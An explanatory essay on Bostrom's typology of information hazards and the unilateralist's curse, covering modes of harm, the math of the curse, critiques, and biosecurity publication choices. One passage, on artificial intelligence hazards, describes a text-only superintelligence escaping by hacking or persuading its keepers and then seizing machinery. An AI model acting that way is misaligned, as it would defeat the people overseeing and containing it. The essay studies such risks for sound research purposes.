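# Information Hazards and the Unilateralist's Curse: Two Ideas from the Future of Humanity Institute

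## Information hazards: Bostrom's definition and typology

An information hazard, or infohazard, is a risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone cause it. The unilateralist's curse is a tendency for harmful projects to go ahead when any one of several well-meaning people can start them alone, because the person with the most optimistic estimate decides for everybody. Both ideas come from the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a University of Oxford research group that worked on large questions about the human future, including the risk of extinction. Biologists and AI developers have since drawn on them when deciding what to publish.

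The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in 2005, initially for three years, and brought in philosophers, computer scientists, mathematicians and economists. In his insider's history, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), Anders Sandberg recalls that in the early years FHI had three salaried researchers besides the director, and that they sometimes wrote on side topics to pay the bills. Relations with the university later worsened. According to FHI's closing statement, the Faculty of Philosophy froze the institute's fundraising and hiring from 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. FHI closed on 16 April 2024. Sandberg concedes that it had put too little effort into university politics.

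Bostrom first set out his typology of information hazards in a 2009 draft, *Information Hazards*, which opens with a line from Ecclesiastes about knowledge increasing sorrow. He published the final version, with the same title and definition, in the *Review of Contemporary Philosophy* in 2011. Bostrom, Sandberg and the philosopher Thomas Douglas circulated a working paper on the unilateralist's curse in 2013 and published it in *Social Epistemology* in 2016.

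### The definition

Bostrom defines an information hazard as a risk from "the dissemination or the potential dissemination of (true) information" that "may cause harm ...". The definition covers only true information. A false report that a carcinogenic drug is safe can kill people, but Bostrom leaves such cases aside because the danger in many of them is obvious. He also leaves aside harm done by commands, such as a dictator's order to invade a country.

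Information can be a hazard even if it never causes harm. *What are information hazards*, by the research group Convergence Analysis, points out that a paper on a plausibly dangerous technology can be an information hazard even if the technology later proves safe. Bostrom's definition also doesn't settle whose harm counts. If the police learn where a criminal is hiding, Bostrom would not ordinarily call that a risk, since the harm to the criminal is rightful, but he adds that it is still an information hazard from the criminal's point of view.

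### Six ways for information to travel

Bostrom classifies information hazards both by the form in which the information is transferred and by the kind of harm it causes. He distinguishes six forms, or "modes".

A *data hazard* comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An *idea hazard* comes from a general idea, even without the details. For example, the idea of using a fission reaction to make a bomb may be all a well-prepared developer needs, and merely showing that a bomb is possible makes it more likely that someone else will try to build one and succeed.

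An *attention hazard* can arise from material that is already in any good library. Someone who wants to do harm must search among countless possible methods. If public debate about defence focuses on viral attacks, that person can infer that viruses deserve a closer look. Clumsy attempts to suppress information can also draw attention to it. Bostrom gives the example of Peter Wright's memoir *Spycatcher*, which he finds rather dull but which became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

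A *template hazard* comes from an example that people imitate, often without noticing, as when a child picks up the habits of delinquent friends. A *signaling hazard* comes from what an act reveals about the person who performs it. For example, able academics avoid some subjects that attract cranks because they fear looking like cranks themselves, so important questions may go unstudied. An *evocation hazard* comes from how information is presented. A vivid account of an event can set off mental processes that a dry account would not.

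### Six kinds of damage

Any of these modes can lead to several kinds of harm, which Bostrom groups into six classes.

| Class of effect | Hazards Bostrom lists | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Adversaries | Enemy, competitiveness, intellectual property, commitment, knowing-too-much | A burglar learns when the owners will be out |
| Social organization and markets | Norm, information asymmetry, unveiling, recognition | Only sellers know which used cars are bad, so wary buyers offer too little for good ones |
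| Irrationality and error | Ideological, distraction and temptation, role model, biasing, de-biasing, neuropsychological, information-burying | A number on a wheel of fortune skews people's guesses about how many countries Africa has |
| Valued states and activities | Psychological reaction, disappointment, spoiler, mindset, belief-constituted value, embarrassment | A relative gives away the result of a match before the replay |
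| Information technology | Information system, infrastructure failure, infrastructure misuse, artificial intelligence | A government database works as designed, and a worse government inherits it |
| Development | Development | Basic physics opens the way to nuclear weapons |

An **enemy hazard** arises when information strengthens an actual or potential enemy and so increases the threat that enemy poses. Camouflage and counter-intelligence are familiar defences. A country can also create the hazard through its own research, if it develops a weapon and the design leaks to an enemy. Bostrom argues that a country far ahead of its rivals may therefore do better to slow down. Suppose it can keep secrets only about one generation of weapons beyond what its rivals have. Faster research then gives both sides more destructive weapons sooner, without widening the gap. If weapons also reach a point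 where little further improvement is possible, the leader gets there early and then loses its advantage as the others catch up. Under these assumptions, the leader's best policy is the slowest pace of research that preserves an acceptable lead. The conclusion depends heavily on the assumptions, which Bostrom offers as possibilities, without measurements of how fast military secrets leak.

A **norm hazard** arises when information could weaken a useful social norm that survives only because people expect one another to follow it. Honest people prosper where corruption is rare but become "suckers" where it is common, so accurate news that corruption is more widespread than people had thought can push a society towards more of it. Bostrom counts money as a norm in this wide sense, since a currency works only while people expect others to accept it.

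He also connects norm hazards with information cascades, in which people copy those ahead of them and ignore their own knowledge. In his example, hundreds of fans are driving to the Glastonbury music festival. Vandals have wrecked the signs at one junction, and each driver's dim memory of the way has a 2/3 probability of being correct. In clear weather, drivers can see which way the cars in front turned.

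Suppose the first two cars turn right, but the third driver remembers the turn as left. If each of the first two drivers followed a private memory, the third driver has two independent clues for right and one for left, so the odds that right is correct are (2/3 × 2/3 × 1/3) to (1/3 × 1/3 × 2/3), or 2 to 1. The third driver sensibly turns right. Everyone behind does the same, because they can't tell from the third car's turn what its driver remembered. The first two drivers are both wrong with probability 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, and in that case every car goes the wrong way and the organizers cancel the festival. In thick fog, nobody can see the car ahead, so all the drivers rely on their own memories. About two thirds arrive, the festival starts, and the rest follow the sound there.

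The average driver chooses a road no worse in clear weather than in fog. If the first two cars split, their choices cancel out and the next two drivers start from the same position. Continuing the calculation gives the crowd a 4/5 probability of settling on the correct road, compared with 2/3 for a driver alone in fog. But in clear weather, drivers tend to go wrong together. A festival needs only some of its audience to find the site unaided, and in fog some almost certainly will.

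In an **artificial intelligence hazard**, the danger comes mostly from a program's cognitive abilities, whatever equipment it starts with. Bostrom distinguishes this from a robot hazard, where the danger comes mostly from a machine's physical powers, as with a vehicle that can launch its missiles on its own initiative. To illustrate an artificial intelligence hazard, he imagines a superintelligence, a system that reasons far better than people do, whose keepers let it communicate only by text. It might hack its way out or talk someone into releasing it. It could then develop new technologies by taking control of machinery or persuading people to act for it.

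The category fits the typology poorly because the definition requires harm from the spread of information, whereas here the harm comes from what a system does. Bostrom partly acknowledges this. His summary table puts the hazard under information technology, but his text says that such risks are mostly not "information system hazards" and can also be classed as risks of technological progress, which is the more natural place for them.

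A **development hazard** arises when progress in a field can give people new technological, organizational or economic powers that have bad consequences, regardless of any particular competition between them. Bostrom's main example is the research in quantum and particle physics before 1945 that laid the foundations for the bombs that killed perhaps 200,000 people in Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Many of the researchers were drawn to physics by the joy of discovery. Bostrom passes no general verdict on them, and notes that many joined the Manhattan Project, the wartime American bomb programme, out of a reasonable fear that Hitler would get the bomb first. But he thinks later scientists who know this history and still proceed as though nothing very bad could come of research are probably negligent. The fields he worries about include biotechnology, molecular nanotechnology and AI.

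Bostrom admits that the line between development hazards and enemy hazards is blurred. A weapon that gives one state an advantage over a particular rival is an enemy hazard for that rival. A technology that is prone to accidents, or to abuse by a wide range of people, is a development hazard, and one invention can be both.

Development hazard is also easy to confuse with *dual use*, a term for knowledge or technology that can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Dual use is a property of the knowledge or technology, and people usually worry that someone will misuse it on purpose. A development hazard is a risk of harm that nobody has to intend. Bostrom mentions medical and agricultural advances that reduce infant mortality and might lead to overpopulation and conflict. Few people would call those advances dual-use for that reason. Conversely, the blueprint of a weapon with no peaceful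 application is hazardous but not dual-use.

Current tests of AI models apply the misuse idea directly. In *WildSEEK* (2026), an evaluation of how language models handle requests for information, a response passes the dual-use test if it stays at a conceptual, analytical or defensive level, and fails if it leaves a harmful actor measurably closer to a goal. This rule suits data hazards well, but idea hazards are harder to classify because the concept alone may be enough to help a sufficiently expert reader.

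### Steering research or leaving it free

Bostrom does not estimate how common or serious these harms are, or how they compare with the benefits of information, and he leaves policy for a companion paper he hoped to write. He does say that the best response is often to carry on as if there were no hazard. The benefits of knowledge may be so large that society invests too little in it even after counting the harms. When a response is needed, there are options besides censorship, such as putting less effort into finding or spreading certain information. When the danger comes from partial information, the remedy may be to release more.

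Bostrom closes with two possible attitudes toward information hazards and does not choose between them. One is to steer research. Universities would qualify their commitment to truth and ask which areas of knowledge to promote, which to leave alone and which perhaps to impede. Since scholars tend to overrate their own fields, outsiders would help make these decisions, and democratic preferences would have more influence over science. The other attitude is a firm commitment to free inquiry. Its defenders can accept that some truths do harm and still hold that people are better off overall if no one tries to curtail inquiry.

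Bostrom suggests that perhaps the strongest reason for that uncompromising stance is itself an information hazard, namely norm hazard. Truth-seeking and honest reporting are fragile norms, and people who allow themselves convenient exceptions may erode them. Defenders of openness can therefore accept that withholding a particular result would prevent some harm and still object to the exception's effect on everyone's expectations.

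Bostrom also warns that restrictions on information have often served special interests. He draws on "The Weapon of Openness", a 1989 essay by Arthur Kantrowitz of Dartmouth College, who wrote that among people with security clearances "access to deeper secrets conveys higher status". This gives them a personal reason to see publication as a threat. Kantrowitz defined openness as "public access to the information needed for the making of public decisions". He accepted that openness also informs adversaries, but argued that a society gains more from it than it loses.

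*Thoughts on The Weapon of Openness*, a later commentary, sets out his reasoning. A secret project cannot call on outside experts to find its mistakes or settle its technical disputes, so internal politics settles the disputes, usually in ways that spare powerful people embarrassment. Outsiders cannot see waste either, so insiders come to tolerate more of it and carry the habit into the next secret project. Secrecy can still work well for a short period, because people recruited in an emergency bring with them the habits of an open society. That would explain the success of the Manhattan Project.

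The commentary also notes that Kantrowitz supplied little evidence, and that private companies routinely develop products in secret without the decay he predicted. In the comments, a reader named Greg adds cases where secrecy seems to have helped. The US National Security Agency (NSA) probably discovered differential cryptanalysis, a method of attacking ciphers, years before it appeared in the open literature. Early nuclear physicists limited what they published, which may have given the Manhattan Project a decisive lead. Greg accepts that secrecy has drawbacks but doubts that they grow steadily with time, as Kantrowitz's argument requires, because the NSA and several defence contractors have worked in secret for decades with no obvious decline. His doubt is reasonable on the evidence offered, but it does not affect the narrower point that Bostrom borrowed from Kantrowitz, that the people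 who decide what stays secret often benefit from the secrecy.

One remedy is to make the decision public while the content stays private. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes this to keep an infohazard exception from becoming "a cover for selective opacity". A committee would review every decision to withhold. It would include at least the lead investigator, a safety reviewer from outside the study and an external expert in the field. The publication would name the members, who would also sign an entry in a public log.

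### Is the category too broad?

Bostrom's definition of an information hazard covers both a blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon and the ending of a film, so calling something an information hazard does not settle what to do about it. The older *Some Information Is too Dangerous to Be on the Internet* (2006) uses a narrower category. It counts information as "dangerous" if it would be morally wrong to use, includes some that corrupts the reader, and concludes that some dangerous information should not spread at all. This category can guide action, but only because its definition already includes a moral judgment.

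The best reply to this objection is that Bostrom set out to supply a vocabulary for easily overlooked risks, and a vocabulary can be broad. Convergence Analysis adds that the concept is most useful for large-scale and technological risks. It also recommends keeping the label for cases where there is a specific reason to expect harm, and otherwise speaking of a "potential information hazard", so that the label doesn't cast suspicion on all of biology. This answers much of the objection. The subtypes are more useful than the general term because a data hazard may call for withholding a few details, while an attention hazard may call for saying less about something already in print.

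A related complaint is that the definition's breadth helps people with something to hide. Because harm to anyone can count, an organization's leader could truthfully call evidence of his own misconduct an infohazard, meaning that it would hurt him, and let his listeners assume that it would hurt them. When someone uses the word, it is sensible to ask who would be harmed and how.

That ambiguity is worse because "infohazard", in fiction and on internet forums, also means knowledge that harms whoever learns it. *Information Hazards*, a topic page on the rationality forum LessWrong, gives as examples both a formula for dangerous cold fusion in a garage and an idea that causes great mental harm. Some critics of Bostrom's usage would keep "infohazard" only for the popular sense. They argue that a hazard should be something its hearer would rather avoid, and that a smallpox genome does not harm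 the person who reads it.

A standard result in decision theory shows how unusual the popular kind of hazard is. Let *u(a)* be the value of taking action *a*, and let *o* be something the agent might observe before acting. Then

max over *a* of E[*u(a)*] ≤ E[ max over *a* of E[*u(a)* | *o*] ]

The left side is the best the agent can expect if it acts without observing. The right side is what it can expect, on average, if it observes first and then chooses the best action. The right side is always at least as large as the left, because the agent can ignore the observation and act as it would have without it. A perfectly rational agent acting alone therefore never expects to be worse off for learning something, provided that learning it uses no resources.

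Bostrom's cases of harm to the knower all break one of the assumptions behind this result. A recovering alcoholic who reads a vivid description of a fine wine lacks perfect self-control. A viewer who is told how a film ends values the suspense itself, not only the choices that knowledge allows. In the game of chicken, where two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses, a driver may gain by wearing a blindfold, but only because the opponent can see it and reacts. The smallpox genome, by contrast, is dangerous simply because people's interests conflict, and what helps one person can hurt others. These large harms to third parties matter most for publication, which is a good reason to keep Bostrom's broad sense and find another name for the popular one. Convergence Analysis favours "knowledge hazards" or "direct information hazards".

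Scholarly and official writing has mostly kept Bostrom's sense of the term, with some drift. *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* (2025) keeps his definition and predicts that information hazards from language models will grow as the models become more capable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) applies the term to the information itself, "information that may be harmful to share", and lists such hazards among the reasons researchers struggle to measure how much AI helps with biological and chemical weapons. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) uses the term for private or sensitive facts that a model leaks or correctly infers, but cautions that a correct inference is not always a hazard, because transparency can also protect people.

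Agreeing on a definition of "infohazard" would still leave the hard part, deciding how much risk is too much. *Why EA biosecurity epistemics are whack*, an essay about biosecurity work in the effective altruism movement, reports that even senior professionals may set different thresholds for what counts as an infohazard, and that newcomers struggle to learn what they may share. If ten laboratories have the same finding and each applies its own threshold, the most permissive one determines whether the finding is released.

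## The unilateralist's curse and the principle of conformity

In 1979 the American magazine *The Progressive* published the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb, which its staff had pieced together themselves. Every government that had the weapon had kept the mechanism secret. The staff believed this secrecy let a small security elite make nuclear policy without public scrutiny, and they judged that ending it was worth the risk of helping countries such as India, Pakistan and South Africa develop a bomb. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses the episode to show how one dissenter can decide a matter for everyone.

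They think it may be too soon to say whether the magazine was wrong. They are equally cautious about Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who realized in 1939 that uranium fission could produce an explosive chain reaction. Rotblat assumed, correctly, that scientists elsewhere were doing similar experiments, and at first vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared a German bomb and confided in colleagues, which, by the paper's account, set off Britain's atomic bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after deciding he had overestimated the German threat.

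Many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia in the mid-nineteenth century. Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, did so in 1859, reportedly saying that a few rabbits "could do little harm". The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

Bostrom and colleagues call a situation *unilateralist* when each member of a group can carry out or spoil an initiative, whatever the others do.

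### Why the most optimistic estimate decides

Suppose *N* agents are each considering the same project. They all want what is best for everyone, and the project's true value, *V\**, is the same whoever carries it out. Each agent forms an estimate equal to *V\** plus an independent random error, and acts if the estimate is positive.

Let *F(x)* be the probability that an error is no larger than *x*. If *V\** is negative, an agent correctly holds back as long as its error is no larger than −*V\**, which has probability *F(−V\*)*. All *N* agents hold back with probability *F(−V\*)^N*, so the probability that at least one of them acts is

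P = 1 − *F(−V\*)^N*

If a project has *V\** = −1 and errors follow a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a single agent would wrongly go ahead 16% of the time. The chance that at least one agent goes ahead is 29% with two agents, 50% with four, 58% with five and 82% with ten. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the paper, proves that this probability approaches 1 as *N* grows, unless errors have an upper limit too low to make the project look good.

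The agents in this model aren't selfish or biased, since each is as likely to guess too low as too high. The group still leans towards action because only one agent has to decide to act. It rarely passes up a good project, and if *V\** = +1, a group of five would wrongly hold back only about once in 10,000 cases.

The unilateralist's curse resembles the *winner's curse* in auctions. When bidders estimate the value of the same item, the highest guess wins and is probably too high. A large overestimate becomes more likely as the number of bidders grows. The winning bidder loses their own money, whereas the unilateralist imposes the loss on everyone while trying to help them.

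The result is compatible with Condorcet's jury theorem, the eighteenth-century argument for trusting large groups. The theorem holds that if each member of a group is more likely than not to be right, and their errors are independent, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows. The majority's view depends on the middle of the group, where errors tend to cancel, while the unilateralist's curse depends on the highest estimate, which drifts further from the truth as the group grows.

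The same arithmetic applies in reverse when any one agent can block a project. If *V\** = +1 and each of five agents has a veto, the chance that somebody wrongly uses it is again 58%. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with the Norse myth of Baldr, whom the goddess of the underworld would release only if everything in the world wept for him, but one giantess refused. They also cite the United Nations Security Council, where each of five permanent members can veto a resolution, although many vetoes reflect national interest more than different estimates of the common good.

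Requiring unanimity therefore does not solve the problem. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, an essay about campaigning for AI systems that may deserve moral consideration, describes free individual action and required consensus as two ends of a spectrum. Projects that need two or three willing participants fall in between, and they too can go ahead when they should not. Under the assumptions above, a project with *V\** = −1 that needs the support of any two of ten agents still has a 49% chance of going ahead.

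### Three ways to conform

Under the *principle of conformity*, an agent acting for the common good in a unilateralist situation should become less likely to act alone or to block alone. The reduction should be large enough that the curse would disappear if everyone did the same. The principle still allows acting alone. Bostrom and colleagues describe three ways to follow it: share information, correct one's own estimate, or defer to others in action while keeping one's own opinion.

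**Sharing information** removes the optimistic outlier if the agents pool what they know and agree on an estimate. The game theorist Robert Aumann proved that perfectly rational agents who start from the same beliefs, and whose current beliefs are common knowledge, cannot disagree. In *Unilateralist*, a message to a mailing list, Sandberg (2012) cited this result in favour of pooling knowledge and deciding jointly, but warned that this works less well in practice. People start from different beliefs, may not know who else is in a position to act, and often still disagree after a full discussion. Pooling can also defeat its purpose when the project is the release of an information hazard, because briefing everyone who might release the information spreads it further.

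Checking one's reasoning helps even when the group never agrees. The essay on digital minds describes ten hypothetical organizations that each misjudge a hard case 10% of the time. The chance that none of them acts wrongly is 0.9^10, or about 35%. If reviews by insiders and outsiders cut each organization's error rate to 3%, the chance rises to about 74%.

**Correcting one's own estimate** requires no communication. Bidders who understand the winner's curse bid less than they think an item is worth, because they consider what it is likely to be worth *if they win*. Similarly, an agent in a unilateralist situation can consider what the project is likely to be worth if its own decision determines whether the project goes ahead, which happens only when everyone else has decided against it.

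Suppose that every agent acts only when its estimate is above some threshold *T*. If *p(V)* is the probability density of the project's value before anyone makes an estimate, the expected value of this rule is

W(T) = ∫ *V p(V)* [1 − *F(T − V)^N*] d*V*

Raising *T* slightly changes the outcome only when one agent's estimate is right at the threshold and all the others are below it. At the best threshold, projects in that position must be worth nothing on average. If they were worth something, a slightly lower threshold would do better, and if they did harm, a slightly higher one would. So the best *T* satisfies

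E[ *V\** | own estimate = *T*, all other estimates < *T* ] = 0

Now let the project's value, like the errors, follow a standard normal distribution. A lone agent should halve its estimate, because the estimate is no more reliable than the prior expectation of zero, but it should still act whenever the estimate is positive. With two agents, the condition becomes

*T* Φ(*T*/√6) = √(2/3) φ(*T*/√6)

where φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative distribution of the standard normal. The solution is *T* ≈ 0.54. By itself an estimate of 0.54 suggests a project worth 0.27, but the news that the other agent's estimate was lower brings the expected value down to zero. With four agents the threshold is about 1. If all four use it, the chance that somebody carries out a project with *V\** = −1 falls from 50% to about 9%. For a project with *V\** = +1, the chance that somebody acts falls only from nearly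 100% to 94%.

Since the agents share one goal, none of them can improve the expected result by departing from the best common rule. But if they all act on their raw estimates, one of them can do better by departing. The LessWrong post *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* shows this with a model of jury voting that Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer published in 1998. Suppose three scientists must decide separately whether to write a risky paper, and each has a favourable or unfavourable impression that is right 75% of the time. One who favours writing reasons that the decision matters only if the other two are against. Two unfavourable impressions outweigh one favourable one, so the chance that the paper is good is 25%, and the scientist should stay silent. But if everyone reasons this way, silence reveals nothing about what the others think, and a scientist with a favourable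 impression should write after all.

Agents who cannot confer can reduce the problem by randomizing. If there are fifteen scientists who want at least even odds that the paper is good, each one who forms a favourable impression should write it about 15% of the time. By the post's formulas, a harmful paper then appears about 43% of the time, compared with 99% if everyone follows their first impression and less than 2% under a majority vote. Even perfectly rational agents therefore do badly when they cannot confer, but randomizing keeps their risk of error from approaching certainty as the group grows.

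Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can do such calculations in practice, where values rarely come as single numbers. **Deferring in action** is less demanding. People keep their own view of the project but let some group procedure decide, which Bostrom and colleagues summarize as "comply in action, defy in thought." Even an arbitrary rule would work. If only the tallest person able to act may decide, the group is no more inclined to act than one person is. But nobody is likely to adopt that rule, and it would not protect against the tallest person's mistakes.

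The table applies the model's assumptions to a group of five.

| Rule | Project with *V\** = −1 goes ahead | Project with *V\** = +1 goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone acts on their own estimate | 58% | Over 99.9% |
| The tallest person decides | 16% | 84% |
| Everyone uses the best threshold (about 1.13) | 8% | 95% |
| The majority decides | 3% | 97% |
| The group acts on its average estimate | 1% | 99% |

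Voting works almost as well as sharing all information because it follows the median estimate, which outliers barely affect. It requires people to find one another and to accept the result. When they can't hold a real vote, each can imagine one and act only if they expect a majority to approve. How well this works depends on how well they can predict one another's votes. Someone who assumes that everyone else shares their opinion will always expect a majority to agree with them, so the imagined vote does nothing to reduce the curse.

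Another option is to defer to existing laws and customs, which many people already accept. But an institution may be biased, and deferring to national law can recreate the problem among countries, since the most permissive one then decides. Where no suitable institution exists, people can create a procedure. In mid-1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety together. The pause held until the Asilomar conference of February 1975, which produced widely accepted guidelines for resuming the work. The scientists reached both agreements by consensus. Asilomar shows that a field can restrain itself for a time, though this community was fairly compact and its members could identify one another.

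### Testing the premises

**Independent errors.** Experts read the same papers and often overlook the same things. If all their errors were identical, a hundred agents would be no more likely to act than one. If half the variance of each agent's error comes from a shared mistake, the chance that one of five carries out a project with *V\** = −1 is about 41%, compared with 58% when errors are independent. Shared errors weaken the curse, but they also make voting a less effective remedy, because a vote cannot correct a mistake that most of the voters share. An agent who overlooks the correlation will also give too much weight to the others' agreement.

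Agents may also differ in reliability and appetite for risk. According to the essay on digital minds, the one who acts alone is then likely to be among the less reliable or more reckless, and may carry out the project badly. People also tend to overrate their own ideas, so whoever comes up with a plan is a poor judge of it.

Economists study a related problem called *free-driving*, in which countries want different amounts of solar geoengineering (cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight), and the country that wants the most can impose it on the rest. Cherry, Kroll and colleagues investigated this prediction experimentally in *Solar Geoengineering, Free‑Driving and Conflict* (2024). As with the unilateralist's curse, one party does too much, but this can happen even if nobody has misjudged anything, because the parties' aims differ. Correcting their estimates would not help, so they have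 to bargain. In a laboratory experiment by Ghidoni, Abatayo and colleagues, letting participants pay one another for restraint had only a modest effect, although in theory it should have solved the problem. A structured framework for agreements worked better than unstructured deals between pairs.

The principle of conformity can also help harmful groups. The 2013 version of the paper describes a cartel of mafia bosses, any of whom could destroy it by leaving. If the bosses believe they serve the common good and follow the principle, each of them will stay, and society will be worse off.

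An agent can correct its estimate only if it realizes that others could act too and has some idea how many. If ten agents each believe that only one other could act, and so use the two-agent threshold of 0.54, the chance that at least one of them carries out a project with *V\** = −1 is 47%. This is well below the 82% for agents who make no correction, but still far too high. Researchers working in secret are especially likely to make this mistake, because they cannot see how many others have reached the same point.

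Bostrom and colleagues mostly consider votes among those able to act, since these agents are often easy to identify. But three agents might vote two to one for something that millions of affected people oppose. The vote can also be skewed because it leaves out people who could have developed the means to act but didn't because they judged the project bad. A country that intends to go ahead whatever the result, on the other hand, arguably should not vote at all. Secret information is another difficulty, since outsiders cannot weigh a discovery without learning it. The 2013 version suggests that the experts imagine how outsiders would vote if they knew the secret, but the experts would then have to predict an opinion that nobody holds yet. Bostrom and colleagues leave the choice of voters open, and it matters a great deal for the hardest historical cases.

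### Mavericks, institutions and the evidence

Bostrom and colleagues raise a historical objection to their own principle. Much of what people now regard as progress began with individuals who defied their contemporaries. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents that revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was. Most of his peers with access to the papers presumably thought a leak would do harm, so he would have kept quiet if he had imagined a vote among them and followed the result.

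One reply is that people may remember the successes of lone dissenters better than their failures. Another is that Ellsberg could have imagined a wider electorate, including members of the public who would have favoured release. This reconciles the example with the principle but weakens the principle, because a potential leaker can usually think of a public that would approve. A better defence is that the principle requires more confidence than usual, not a majority, so someone with overwhelming evidence may still go ahead. Ellsberg and his colleagues were also probably not pursuing the same ends, in which case the model does not describe them.

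Bostrom and colleagues mainly reply that the curse could be real and still have done good on balance. If scholars of past ages deferred too much to authority, a bias towards acting alone would have offset some of that deference. The 2013 version adds that humanity may simply have been lucky, having in effect taken one large gamble on science that happened to turn out well. If it was luck, people should now adopt the principle, but if the curse has been offsetting excessive deference, removing it could make things worse wherever that excess persists. Bostrom and colleagues suspect that the excess has largely disappeared from science, since scientists now win prizes for originality.

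Hornbein (2020) argues in the LessWrong post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* that the excess persists. Conformity, loyalty, the punishment of dissenters and the difficulty of finding better ways to do things still hold people back, and a general principle of conformity would hold them back further. Hornbein's examples of beneficial unilateralists include Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery, Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Nazis, and Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands. Tubman and Schindler opposed people whose aims they rejected, so they fall outside the model. Semmelweis fits better, because other doctors also wanted their patients to live.

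Hornbein accepts that some areas, such as weapons technology, require particular caution, but argues that people there already understand the dangers and that altruists acting alone are a minor factor. Rotblat and *The Progressive* are difficult cases for that claim. Hornbein's advice to argue from specific harms is sound when people can identify those harms in advance. In the comments, one reader worries that fear of the curse will discourage the independent thinking a group needs for its agreement to mean anything, and proposes "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally", which is very nearly the paper's own slogan. Another commenter doubts that the historical record is a good guide to inventions with irreversible global effects.

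In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Stuart Armstrong (2016), then at Oxford, accepts the theory but argues that institutions built to solve other problems often manage this one as well. International negotiations, for example, make countries share information and compare their estimates. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should normally pass it on, because later trials exist to catch such dangers. Most new businesses fail, yet a market economy benefits when founders try ideas that most people think worthless. In these cases an optimist can start something, but others have a chance to stop it before it does much harm.

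Armstrong makes exceptions for tail risks, under-regulated areas and new technologies. Societies prepare badly for *tail risks*, meaning very unlikely but extremely harmful outcomes, because they happen so rarely that people forget them. Experts also have little data on these risks and must rely on models, so their estimates vary more and the curse gets worse. In under-regulated areas, nobody else is checking. When companies introduced leaded petrol in the 1920s, governments had no effective way to catch the pollution, so its designer should have taken much more care. New technologies often have no rules at all, and a large technology company can reach so many people at once that regulators may be unable to reverse a popular but harmful product. Armstrong places future AI in all three groups. These exceptions usefully limit the principle and answer much of Hornbein's complaint about drag,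 since most everyday innovation falls outside them.

*It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments on whether people already hold back enough. The 1,518 participants included elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, lawyers and judges, who responded to scenarios, and members of the public, who played games. People often imposed an outcome that their own information suggested was only slightly better than the alternative, even when others might know more. But they also disliked being solely responsible for a bad result, and sometimes declined to impose an outcome that looked good. The first tendency was usually stronger, so people acted alone too often. Fear of responsibility made this less common when only a few people could act and they knew that the stakes were high.

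The evidence from auctions and juries is more encouraging. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* cites a 2003 study in which firms bidding in US federal auctions allowed for the winner's curse impressively well, and a 2000 experiment in which individual jurors broadly followed the best strategy for voting when verdicts must be unanimous. But firms that bid repeatedly can learn from overpaying, while someone deciding whether to publish a dangerous discovery may face the choice only once and have no earlier mistake to learn from.

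Group size seems to matter most. In one game that Lewis and colleagues ran, a prize is in box A or box B, and the group opens A unless at least one player insists on B. Each player gets a private clue and learns how reliable it is. *Unilateralist*, Baldava's 2025 simulation of the game, uses formulas fitted to the experimental data. In a group of three playing for a one-cent prize, the average player insists on B only if the clue is at least 76% reliable, close to the optimal 75%. In a group of forty, the average player's threshold is about 77%, but the optimal one is about 96%.

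## Use in biosecurity: deciding what to publish

Bostrom and colleagues open their paper on the unilateralist's curse with an invented case in which vaccine researchers accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most of them want to keep the discovery secret, but one mentions it at a conference, and the details soon become widely known. Real biologists face milder versions of this choice, and FHI researchers tried to advise them. In *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (2018), Gregory Lewis, Piers Millett and three colleagues applied Bostrom's definition of an information hazard to the life sciences. Four of the five, including Sandberg, worked at FHI. Lewis and colleagues argue that security rules in biology still focus on physical samples, although information is increasingly the greater worry.

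### Openness and secrecy

Gregory Lewis and colleagues think the usual framing of the problem, as a trade-off between openness, which speeds up science, and secrecy, which protects the public, leaves out most of what matters. Few biological findings are purely safe or purely dangerous. Research on how a common medicine works might help someone make it ineffective, while an alarming result might prompt health agencies to prepare. US policy at the time covered seven kinds of experiment on a list of named pathogens and toxins, but hazardous work can easily fall outside such a list.

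The danger also depends on who might use the information. Only a state could build a nuclear weapon, even with perfect instructions, whereas one person could exploit a flaw in a bank's software. In biology, would-be attackers may lack money, time, equipment or *tacit knowledge*, the practical skill that scientists learn at the bench and seldom write down. The danger depends too on what attackers could discover for themselves. If the only plausible attackers are a few sophisticated groups, they probably already know any fact that is easy to find, so publishing it mainly helps defenders. If there are many unsophisticated attackers, publishing the same fact may help them past a step that most could not have managed alone. A virologist, however, has little means of knowing which kind of attacker to expect.

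Both openness and secrecy can backfire. When Western powers publicly renounced biological weapons in the Geneva protocol, Japan concluded that they considered such weapons useful and developed its own. American worry about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start a programme. Secrecy can leave well-meaning researchers unaware of a danger and prevent others from preparing for it. Late attempts at secrecy may be worst of all, because a public row over a paper creates an attention hazard by drawing notice to the dangerous information.

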